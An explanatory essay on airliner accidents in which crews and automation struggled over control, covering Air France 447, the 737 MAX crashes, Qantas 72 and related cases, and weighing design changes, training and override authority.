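To descend faster, the pilot flying selected the "flight level change speed" mode. The aircraft was below the altitude set on the autopilot panel, so the automation began a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the airspeed. According to the NTSB's account, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, neither the two pilots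 at the controls nor the third pilot observing them noticed the change.

The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. NTSB slides describe an informal practice in which pilots turn off both flight directors and then turn the one on the pilot monitoring's side back on. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this practice. With the autopilot disconnected, having both flight directors off at once returns the 777's autothrottle to its speed mode. The NTSB found that the two were never off at the same time on this flight.

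The aircraft crossed the correct path at about 500 feet, where Asiana's procedures required a stable approach. Its engines were at idle and it was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute, a rate at which it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. The pilot monitoring was an instructor with the authority to take over, but he did not make the required callout at 500 feet. As the descent steepened, he said only "sink rate", according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. He called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots against a target of 137, and added thrust too late to climb away.

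According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated speed control, monitored poorly and decided too late to abandon the landing. It cited the complexity of the automatic systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors. The NTSB told the airline to reinforce its procedures for autopilot inputs and callouts, and asked the FAA to review how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed. The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics quoted Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, as saying that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties".

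### Authority without a correct picture

All four captains had final authority over the flight, and their crews had controls that could have stopped the chain of events in time, but the crews did not know they needed to use them. Neither a rule giving the captain more authority nor a better disconnect button would have changed this.

In each cockpit, the crew had evidence that something was wrong, but some of it had an innocent explanation. The Air Inter captain saw a high speed and treated it as a speed problem. At Amsterdam, idle thrust was consistent with the crew's need to slow down. At Nagoya, the aircraft would not descend and seemed to need a harder push. The Commission of Investigation cited psychological research to explain why such beliefs last: people notice signals that fit their picture of the situation more easily than signals that contradict it, and can hold on to that picture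 despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

Mode displays are easy to miss. The Commission calculated that a pilot can read the A320's mode letters only when looking within about two degrees of them. A box appeared around a new mode for ten seconds, which could attract the pilot's eye, but the pilot still had to look directly at the letters to learn what had changed. A pilot working on a navigation problem and looking at another screen could miss the box altogether.

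A second pilot also gives less protection than the formal division of work suggests, because people who work on the same problem from the same displays can easily overlook the same thing. Both Air Inter pilots were absorbed in the same course correction, so neither was checking the descent. All three pilots in the Asiana cockpit missed the change to HOLD.

The remedies differ more than the term "mode confusion" suggests. Displaying -3300 in full addresses the Air Inter slip, if mode confusion or a misread number was the cause. That change would not have helped at Nagoya, where the autopilot needed to disconnect when a pilot pushed against it. At Amsterdam, the throttles would still have responded to a false height reading even if the labels had been clearer.

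### Crew error or poor design

The case against the crews is that basic instruments showed the correct speeds and altitudes, and airline procedures required the pilots to check them. A timely callout could have prevented at least three of the crashes without any change to the aircraft. The NTSB leaned toward this view in its statement on Asiana, which put the crew's actions in the probable cause and the systems' complexity among the contributing factors.

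One argument against the designs is that trained crews made these mistakes. The Commission of Investigation reported that many pilots confused the A320's vertical modes during training, and that the confusion had become dangerous in a few cases in service. It thought pressure could weaken cross-checking again "whatever the level of training may be". A manufacturer that relies on crews to catch an error therefore needs to know how reliably they do.

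Certifiers had not measured this. They had considered a fault in which the A320's panel passed a wrong descent value to the autopilot. Test crews found the fault easy to detect and correct, so the certifiers classed its consequences as minor above 400 feet and accepted an estimated rate of one occurrence per 100,000 flight hours. The Commission objected that crews detect a fault only with some probability, so calling it "detectable" leaves out the flights on which nobody detects it. It added that test crews often knew what to expect.

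Using that label meant assuming that crews would almost never miss a wrong value. Certification rules limited catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. If an undetected wrong value usually destroys the aircraft, as the Commission believed, crews could miss no more than one case in 10,000 at the estimated fault rate. In service, investigators had identified one defective panel in 1.4 million hours, or roughly one per million. Even at that lower rate, crews could miss only one case in 1,000. Crews have the same means of catching their own wrong entries as they have of catching a panel fault, and they make wrong entries more often.

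The case for blaming the design has weak points too. The Commission said it was "totally unable" to demonstrate that the layout of the A320's controls had caused the Air Inter crash. Its criticisms of the display rested partly on psychological theories it admitted were unsettled, and nobody had systematically compared the A320 with other aircraft. The voice recording also showed that the crew worked together poorly.

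The crews missed the last chance to prevent these accidents, but the aircraft's design is a better guide to preventing similar ones. A new display or disconnect function is there on every flight of the modified aircraft, even when the crew is tired or inexperienced, while a reminder to monitor carefully depends on each crew following it every time. Investigators still had good reason to recommend both, because a design change usually removes one known hazard, and monitoring is the only defence against hazards nobody has found yet.

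### The errors that crews catch

These investigations provide strong evidence of how a crash happened. The jolt in the Air Inter elevator data nearly settles which mode was active. But investigators choose their cases by outcome. A crew that sets -33, sees the nose drop and corrects the entry five seconds later is rarely investigated, so we can't tell from accident reports what share of these errors crews catch.

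The Commission of Investigation believed that crews generally caught vertical-mode errors quickly, but did not know how often such errors occurred. From reported incidents, it estimated that roughly one error per 100,000 flying hours went unnoticed for some time. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would imply about 14 such errors. The Commission considered incident reporting inadequate, so the true number may well be higher. In some known cases, the crew noticed the error only when a ground proximity alarm sounded or when they saw the ground.

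Albright writes that the autothrottle on the Amsterdam aircraft had gone into the same landing mode on two earlier flights, neither of which ended in a crash. Two flights are too few to estimate how often crews notice the error, and they do not show whether those crews were more attentive or had more time. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to observe crews on ordinary flights, or introduce the error in simulator sessions and count the crews that notice.

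## Accidents in which the automation handed control back and the crew lost it

In the Strasbourg and Nagoya crashes, the autopilot was still on when the crews lost track of what it was doing. A different danger arises when the autopilot switches itself off, usually because something else has gone wrong, and the pilots must immediately fly by hand.

The best-documented case is Air France flight 447, the Airbus A330 at the centre of the French manslaughter case. On 1 June 2009 it was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later. The flight recorders lay under 3,900 metres of water for almost two years before France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, recovered them. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from the recorders' data.

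There are three main explanations for what the crew did. The pilots may have lacked the skill to fly by hand at that altitude, they may have misunderstood the situation, or the aircraft may have given them misleading cues. All three have some support, but in different parts of the flight.

### Who was in charge

Long flights carry a third pilot so that the others can rest. At 02:01:58 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest. Under the airline's manual, a relief pilot makes the captain's decisions in his absence. The captain had given that role to the copilot in the right-hand seat, who was also the pilot flying, but had not said so in front of both copilots.

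The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other copilot, who took the captain's seat as pilot monitoring, had 6,547 hours and a management job in the airline's operations centre. The BEA found that he gradually took the lead, although nobody had transferred command to him.

The aircraft was entering a belt of tropical storms. The pilot flying had mentioned the turbulence several times and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the captain had given him no clear instruction. The investigators thought this added to his anxiety. They found no fault in the captain's handover that would have changed what followed, and most of the airline's captains rested at the same stage of the flight.

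### Forty-six seconds of manual flight

An airliner calculates its speed from the pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures with forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three, each feeding a separate system. Ice crystals can build up inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them, usually for a minute or two.

At 02:10:05 the speed readings fell and the autopilot disconnected. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of control rules that does less to keep the aircraft within safe flight limits. Under alternate law the pilot can stall the aircraft and gets only a warning, whereas normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes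 too steep and the wings lose much of their lift.

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved the sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA simulated the same moments without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

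That simulation is the best evidence of a handling problem. In cruise, the angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning, so the aircraft needed small, gentle corrections. The investigators called the pilot's inputs abrupt and excessive, and attributed them to shock, the unfamiliar control law and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

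The blocked probes also made his display show a false drop in altitude of about 330 feet, because the computers use speed to correct the altitude reading. He may have pulled back to regain that height, but the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, far faster than necessary. The BEA could not establish why he kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on the roll, acting on his earlier wish to climb, or too overloaded to notice.

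The climb slowed the aircraft. An A330 cruising at that height moves through the air at about 460 knots. If it gains 3,000 feet purely by exchanging speed for height, it slows to about 380 knots.

At 02:10:16 the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds", so the crew had identified part of the problem within 11 seconds. The procedure for this was to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director's guidance bars, and set a known pitch and thrust, but neither pilot called for it. The flight-control computers had detected a fault pattern typical of blocked probes, but the central warning display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and protections. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast.

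The pilot monitoring read out these messages, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds of false readings and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb.

The pilot monitoring then went back to the fault. He changed the source of his colleague's speed display, which accidentally prolonged the false readings on that side, and started calling the captain. He had recognised that the climb was the most urgent problem, but did not stay with it until it was fixed.

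### A stall warning that stopped

The stall warning began sounding continuously at 02:10:51. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up, when he needed to lower it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

Neither pilot mentioned the continuous stall warning. They may not have registered it, since an altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. They may also have disbelieved it, because two brief stall warnings had sounded just after the autopilot disconnected. Four seconds before the continuous warning began, the flight director's bars had reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the pilot at the controls roughly followed them.

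Later he said "I have the impression we have speed", closed the throttles and tried to extend the airbrakes, as a pilot would if the aircraft were flying too fast. The BEA thought he might have mistaken the shaking and noise of the stall for signs of excessive speed. A speed-trend arrow had also briefly indicated acceleration when the sensors cleared. He used full thrust with the nose high, which resembled the stall procedure for take-off, but at 38,000 feet the engines could not power the aircraft out of the stall.

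At 02:11:37 the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took control. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately, without saying so.

The captain returned at 02:11:42. The aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it less than ten minutes earlier, but it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. To prevent false alarms, the system ignored the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, and the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the readings had dropped below that limit.

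This made the warning misleading as well as intermittent. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the sensor readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. A pilot judging by the sound alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

The fault in the stall warning better explains why the captain failed to recognise the stall than why the aircraft stalled. The warning had sounded continuously for most of the minute before he returned to the cockpit, and the BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover by then. The copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything, but they did not describe the climb, and he had no time to question them properly.

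The crew never identified the stall. Shortly before 02:13:50, both copilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, still falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

### What other crews did with the same fault

The BEA reviewed 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and none of those crews lost control.

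| | The 13 other flights | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All 13 | Yes |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign of it on any flight | No |
| Duration of false speed readings | Up to 3 minutes 20 seconds without a break | 29 seconds on the left-hand display |
| Altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | A climb of about 3,000 feet, then a fall to the sea |

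Failing to use the procedure therefore cannot by itself explain the crash, because the other crews did not use it either. Those crews generally held a normal cruise attitude or descended, and five descended deliberately after a stall warning. Flight 447 differed most in its pitch, because the pilot flying raised the nose and then did not lower it far enough.

In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 also pulled back at first when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees up and the stall warning sounded several times. Their handling was rough, but they responded to each warning by pushing forward hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

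The review shows that ordinary crews could handle the failure, but not how reliably they would do so. The investigators chose the 13 flights because they had enough data on them, so the flights are not a random sample. The sample is also small. If one crew in ten lost control after this fault, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that all 13 crews would cope.

It also shows a weakness in how the industry had used its experience. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew about the blocked probes and were replacing some of them. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no earlier flight had strayed dangerously far. They had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. The BEA compared crews' accounts of 17 similar events and found that many of the pilots had thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation, and some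 had seen no reason to apply the procedure.

### What the investigators wanted pilots to practise

The investigators asked whether a different crew would have responded the same way. They thought the disconnection would have surprised any crew, and that others could well have ignored the first brief stall warning. They did not reach a similar conclusion about the prolonged nose-up input. The BEA thus supported a combination of all three explanations. Its summary mostly lists what the crew did or failed to do, while its analysis traces many of these failings to training and cockpit design. Its mandate excludes assigning blame, which the French courts dealt with separately.

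Both copilots had practised handling a loss of speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. But that exercise took place at low altitude, they expected it, and it did not produce the stream of messages they saw over the Atlantic. They had practised approaching a stall only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the A320, again at low altitude and with advance notice.

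The BEA made 41 safety recommendations. Those on training called for regular practice in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. The investigators also wanted pilots to experience the reduced control laws and to practice working together when surprised. Other recommendations covered simulators, cockpit design and the relief of the captain. More manual flying alone would not meet these aims, because a pilot can land by hand every week and still never feel how an A330 responds at 35,000 feet in alternate law.

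### AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard. Rappler reported that Indonesian investigators found that faulty equipment and the crew's "inability to control the aircraft" had led to the crash.

According to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*, a cracked solder joint had caused repeated faults in the rudder control system. A crew member tried to reset the system by pulling a circuit breaker, which the recommended procedures did not allow. This disconnected the autopilot and changed the control law. Nine seconds passed before either pilot made a manual input. The aircraft then climbed rapidly, stalled and never recovered.

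The speed sensors were not blocked, so this case is weaker evidence that misleading cues cause such accidents and stronger evidence that poor handling and misunderstanding do. The pilots had also caused the disconnection themselves, apparently without expecting it.

The airline's pilots had reportedly not practised upset recovery, which is recovery from a stall or an extreme attitude, on the A320. The training manual reportedly stated that the protections on Airbus aircraft made such training unnecessary. On both flights, the event that disconnected the autopilot also removed the protection against stalling, so the argument against upset training no longer applied when the pilots needed it. ICAO's standards for pilot licensing and airline operations now include upset training, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeroplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2025).

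The first officer was flying. The captain, who was in his seat, reportedly gave instructions and moved his own sidestick, but never properly took over. On an Airbus, the computers add the two pilots' stick inputs unless one pilot presses a priority button. A captain who pushes forward while the first officer pulls back may therefore have little effect on the aircraft.

### Why a wreck cannot prove that skill has eroded

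If automation eroded a pilot's skill, the same pilot must once have flown better by hand. But accident investigators see one performance, under extreme stress, and rarely have a comparable measurement from earlier in the pilot's career, let alone from before the pilot began using automation.

The pilot flying on flight 447 qualified on the highly automated A320 in 2004, three years after getting his professional licence, and spent the rest of his career on Airbus aircraft. His training record suggests that he may never have learned to fly by hand at high altitude, so he may have had no such skill to lose. He also held a glider licence, so he had presumably practised stalls by hand. We cannot tell from the flight recorder whether that skill had faded or shock prevented him from using it.

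Experience records don't settle the matter either. The pilot monitoring had 4,479 hours on the A330 and A340, but he had not landed an A330 between 9 March and the outward flight to Rio, almost three months later. His total hours suggest he was well practised and the gap in landings suggests he wasn't, but neither measures how well he could control the aircraft after an autopilot failure in cruise.

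Routine checks offered little help because, as the BEA noted, inspectors observed only about 80 of Air France's 350,000 flights a year, and crews knew what inspectors expected of them. An internal Air France safety review found that some long-haul pilots, and some whom the airline had trained from scratch, had poor flying skills. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show whether those pilots had once flown better or whether automation was responsible.

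The 13 other flights count against the simplest version of the erosion argument, because their crews flew equally automated aircraft and kept control. Skill may still have declined across the profession, leaving most pilots with enough skill to handle a short, fairly stable failure. Testing that idea requires measuring the same pilots repeatedly or comparing pilots with different amounts of practice.

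### Authority within seconds

On flight 447, the captain had delegated his authority to one copilot, but the other had informally taken the lead, and the two took the controls from each other within a few seconds. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the captain arrived 51 seconds after that. He had the most authority aboard but knew less than either copilot about what had just happened. On the AirAsia flight, the captain was present throughout, but his authority did not give him control of the aircraft.

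Naming a commander in advance is therefore not enough. When the automation hands back control, authority has to pass within seconds to someone who already knows the aircraft's speed, attitude and control law and has practised flying it in that condition.

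## Accidents that turned on whether the pilot or the software could overrule the other

When ice blocked the speed sensors on flight 447, the software that normally prevents a stall shut off, and the pilots could then stall the aircraft. Other crews have had the opposite problem, when software kept moving the controls after they wanted it to stop. A pilot's options in that situation depend largely on how the manufacturer divided control between pilot and software.

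### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or wheel sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore alter or block the pilot's commands. Manufacturers use this for envelope protection, software that stops or resists inputs that would take the aircraft beyond safe limits.

Airbus sets hard limits on what a pilot can command. In normal law, holding an A320's sidestick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees at most. Pulling it fully back produces either a load of 2.5 times gravity or the highest angle of attack the software allows, whichever comes first. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) apply limits on pitch and load, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*.

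Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by using enough force. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the wheel pushes back towards a shallower turn, and near a stall the control column becomes harder to pull back.

The argument for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has to react without thinking. With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull fully back and get close to the best climb the wings can deliver, without judging how near the stall is. With a soft limit, the pilot has to stop pulling at the right moment, and the pilot flying on flight 447 pulled back through a continuous stall warning.

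Soft limits make more sense when the designers have failed to foresee something. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled more than five times the force of gravity to get out of a dive over the Pacific. They damaged the aircraft but landed it. Hard limits would have blocked that pull, although they might also have prevented the dive.

Turning off the protections is harder on an Airbus, which has no single switch for it, than on a Boeing 777, where one switch disconnects the main flight-control computers. The Airbus computers drop into alternate or direct law, which reduce or remove the protections, after certain failures or when a pilot switches off some of the units that supply them with data. In November 2014, frozen sensors on an A321 near Bilbao led the protections to push the nose down against the pilots' inputs. Airbus crews then received an emergency procedure telling them to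 switch off two of the three air-data units if it happened again. On either aircraft, the pilot first has to work out that the protection is at fault.

### The two flights of one Lion Air aircraft

Boeing had a reputation for letting pilots overrule the software, but the 737 MAX did not live up to it. Cables and hydraulics still link the pilot to the MAX's main control surfaces, unlike in the fly-by-wire 777. But Boeing had added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which could move the stabiliser by itself. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, writes that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high.

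MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the software lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

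On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS, the software pushing the nose down, relied on a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed less each time and could not hold the nose up.

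The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and pulling back on the column did not stop it. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted nose-down electric trim, but Boeing bypassed this for MCAS because a pilot would probably be pulling back in the situation MCAS was designed for. The Nagoya crew had encountered a similar design 24 years earlier, when pushing the wheel did not cancel the autopilot's commands to the stabiliser.

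Pilots could override MCAS with two cut-out switches beside the thrust levers, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They could then turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", an older and well-known failure in which the trim moves without a command, included these switches. Boeing expected crews to recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway, and assumed in its safety assessment that they would begin to counter the movement within about three seconds.

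That assumption did not account for much of what the crew would see and hear. In its simulator tests, Boeing produced the unwanted trim directly, without simulating a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a sensor failure, including a shaking control column that warns of a stall and disagreement between the two pilots' speed and altitude displays. An MCAS fault also moved the trim intermittently, whereas pilots expected runaway trim to be continuous.

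The same aircraft had flown from Bali to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor, and that crew also struggled with the trim. They did not know about MCAS, but they noticed that the stabiliser was moving when it should not and stopped it by moving the switches to cut-out. They then trimmed by hand and completed the flight. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could help.

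The comparison is unusually close because both flights were on the same aircraft, with the same fault, less than a day apart. It shows that a crew could stop the system without knowing it existed. Two crews are too few to show that most crews would do so, and the crew that recovered had an extra pilot with them.

The override worked for one flight, but the information needed to make the next flight safe did not reach the people who needed it. KNKT found that the pilots' record of the fault was incomplete and that mechanics did not correct the problem. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, an advance copy of the report stated that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

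The Indonesian investigators blamed more than the software, listing nine contributing factors that ranged from design to maintenance and crew performance (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

### A crew that knew about MCAS

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to counteract it, but this knowledge did not save the next crew to face a faulty sensor. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and all 157 people aboard died, according to Reuters' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* (2022).

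The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS but, on the MAX, also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheel. On the previous generation of 737s, a crew could cut off automatic trim and keep the electric switches working. The Ethiopian pilots could now trim only with the manual trim wheel. The engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying very fast, so air pressure on the tail made that wheel too hard to turn. The crew reconnected the electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

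American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about whether the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 could have recovered. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of false sensor data, and called its activation "unrecoverable", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB replied that a crew using existing procedures could have recovered, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB and the French BEA each published their own comments, which Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls highly unusual for both agencies.

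The two positions are closer than they sound. A crew that had reduced thrust early and trimmed out the nose-down force before using the switches would have had a much better chance of recovering. A minute or two later, at high speed, using the same switches left the crew with a trim wheel they could not move. The NTSB's argument is good evidence that recovery was possible, but weaker evidence of how many ordinary crews would have managed it with a stall warning shaking the column just after take-off.

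They also disputed how well Boeing had informed the pilots. The NTSB thought it was misleading to criticise a lack of documentation, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. But Aviation Week reports that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on written instructions and had not required formal training. A pilot could therefore have read about MCAS without ever feeling it move the stabiliser or trying to turn the hand wheel at high speed.

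One of the three crews known to have flown with this fault kept control. If Boeing's safety case required almost every crew to do so, these flights are strong evidence against it, even though the sample is small.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In 2019 Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, and would activate only once in response to a false reading. Boeing would also limit MCAS so that the pilot could always overcome it with the control column. Regulators later required pilots to train for the changes in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

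Comparing the sensors deals with the fault before the pilot notices anything. If that check fails, the limit on MCAS means that pulling back, the pilot's natural reaction, has some effect again. The new training matters more for the problems these two changes don't solve. If Boeing had only described the old MCAS in the manual, the software would still have relied on one sensor.

### Protections that acted on false data

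A hard limit on the pilot also depends on accurate data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

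The other two units were working normally. The software was supposed to ignore a brief false value, or spike, by using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived just as that interval ended, the computers could accept it as real. They then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre, quotes the Australian finding that this "design limitation" and the failure of one unit together caused the accident.

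The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, at first without apparent effect. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A second pitch-down followed a few minutes later. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that 119 people were injured. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on the Australian coast, about an hour after the failure.

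More authority would not have helped this captain. Better knowledge of the software would not have helped him much during the first pitch-down either, because no pilot can identify a false data spike and switch off the right unit in two seconds. Airbus later changed how the computers processed angle-of-attack data.

Qantas 72 and flight 447 show a difficulty neither manufacturer can avoid. When sensor data become unreliable, the protections can shut off, as on flight 447, and leave a startled crew without them, or they can stay on and may then counteract a crew that is flying correctly. Comparing several sensors reduces the risk of choosing wrongly, but the rule for combining their values matters as well as their number, since Qantas 72 had three units and two of them were healthy.

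### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

A more recent case is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account as republished on NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site. The crew diverted to Tampa.

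The autopilot stayed on. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* cites an early NTSB statement that the aircraft descended without control for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably while control was switching between the two ELACs. The airline identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it. One automatic system corrected another, and the pilots had little chance to overrule either.

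On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with the previous version. The European regulator required this before an affected aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, and SIDC reports that fewer than 100 were still on the ground by 1 December. Airbus had warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

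Airbus's public explanation was that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data needed by the flight controls (Kammel and Philip, 2025). A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. But SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. A large solar storm came on 11 November, after the incident.

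The NTSB has been more cautious than either. It reports that Airbus had preliminarily identified a concern with the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor". It does not state that radiation caused the pitch-down, and the investigation remained open in 2026.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a safety-software engineer, explains that blaming a particle is only part of the explanation, because engineers know that such errors happen and design for them. Three computers may do the same calculation and outvote one that has gone wrong, or software may keep three copies of an important value. Daniels suspects that the L104 update introduced a function that other computers did not check and that lacked enough protection in the software, though he says that he, like everyone outside the investigation, can only guess. Reverting to the old version suggests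 that the software made the difference, but Airbus has not published the details needed to test his explanation.

### When the pilot is the danger

The loss of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, is an argument against the stronger human override that the two MAX crashes support. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot waited until he was alone, locked the cockpit door and deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, as FLYING's *Germanwings Final Report Released* recounts. All 150 people aboard died.

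He did not have to override the automation to crash the aircraft. According to the BEA's report, as quoted by Code7700, a website for pilots, the selected altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet within one second at 9:30:53. One second later the autopilot began an ordinary descent. The aircraft stayed within the speed and attitude limits that the envelope protections enforce, so they did not prevent its controlled descent into a mountain.

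The captain was still the pilot in command and had more than ten minutes to act, but he was locked outside the cockpit and could not reach the controls. The BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) records the first of five violent blows on the door at 9:39:30. Ground proximity warnings began at 9:40:41, and the aircraft struck the mountain 25 seconds later. The door lock was meant to keep hijackers out by letting someone inside refuse entry, so it gave the final decision to whoever was in the cockpit, whatever that person's rank or intentions.

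On the previous flight, the co-pilot had made similar altitude selections while the autopilot was already descending, so they did not affect the aircraft's path. According to FLYING, the BEA's 11 recommendations concentrated on detecting and treating mental illness in pilots, medical confidentiality and support. These measures aim to prevent the danger before the flight, because any device that can overrule a pilot could also overrule a good one if it fails or an intruder takes control of it.

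### Automatic escape from the ground

Fighter aircraft offer the best-documented case for letting software take control from a person. Pilots of fast jets can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or focus so closely on a target that they fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), a US Air Force laboratory article.

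The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air Combat Command quotes a design rule that it should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can still override it.

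In one save, an allied pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright. An unconscious pilot cannot pull out of a dive, so this is strong evidence that the software prevented a death.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, probably an older count. Both organisations helped develop the system and have an interest in its success, but even a much lower number would be hard to dismiss because each save rests on a recorded flight path. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of deaths from ground collisions is an estimate, which the list of saves cannot confirm.

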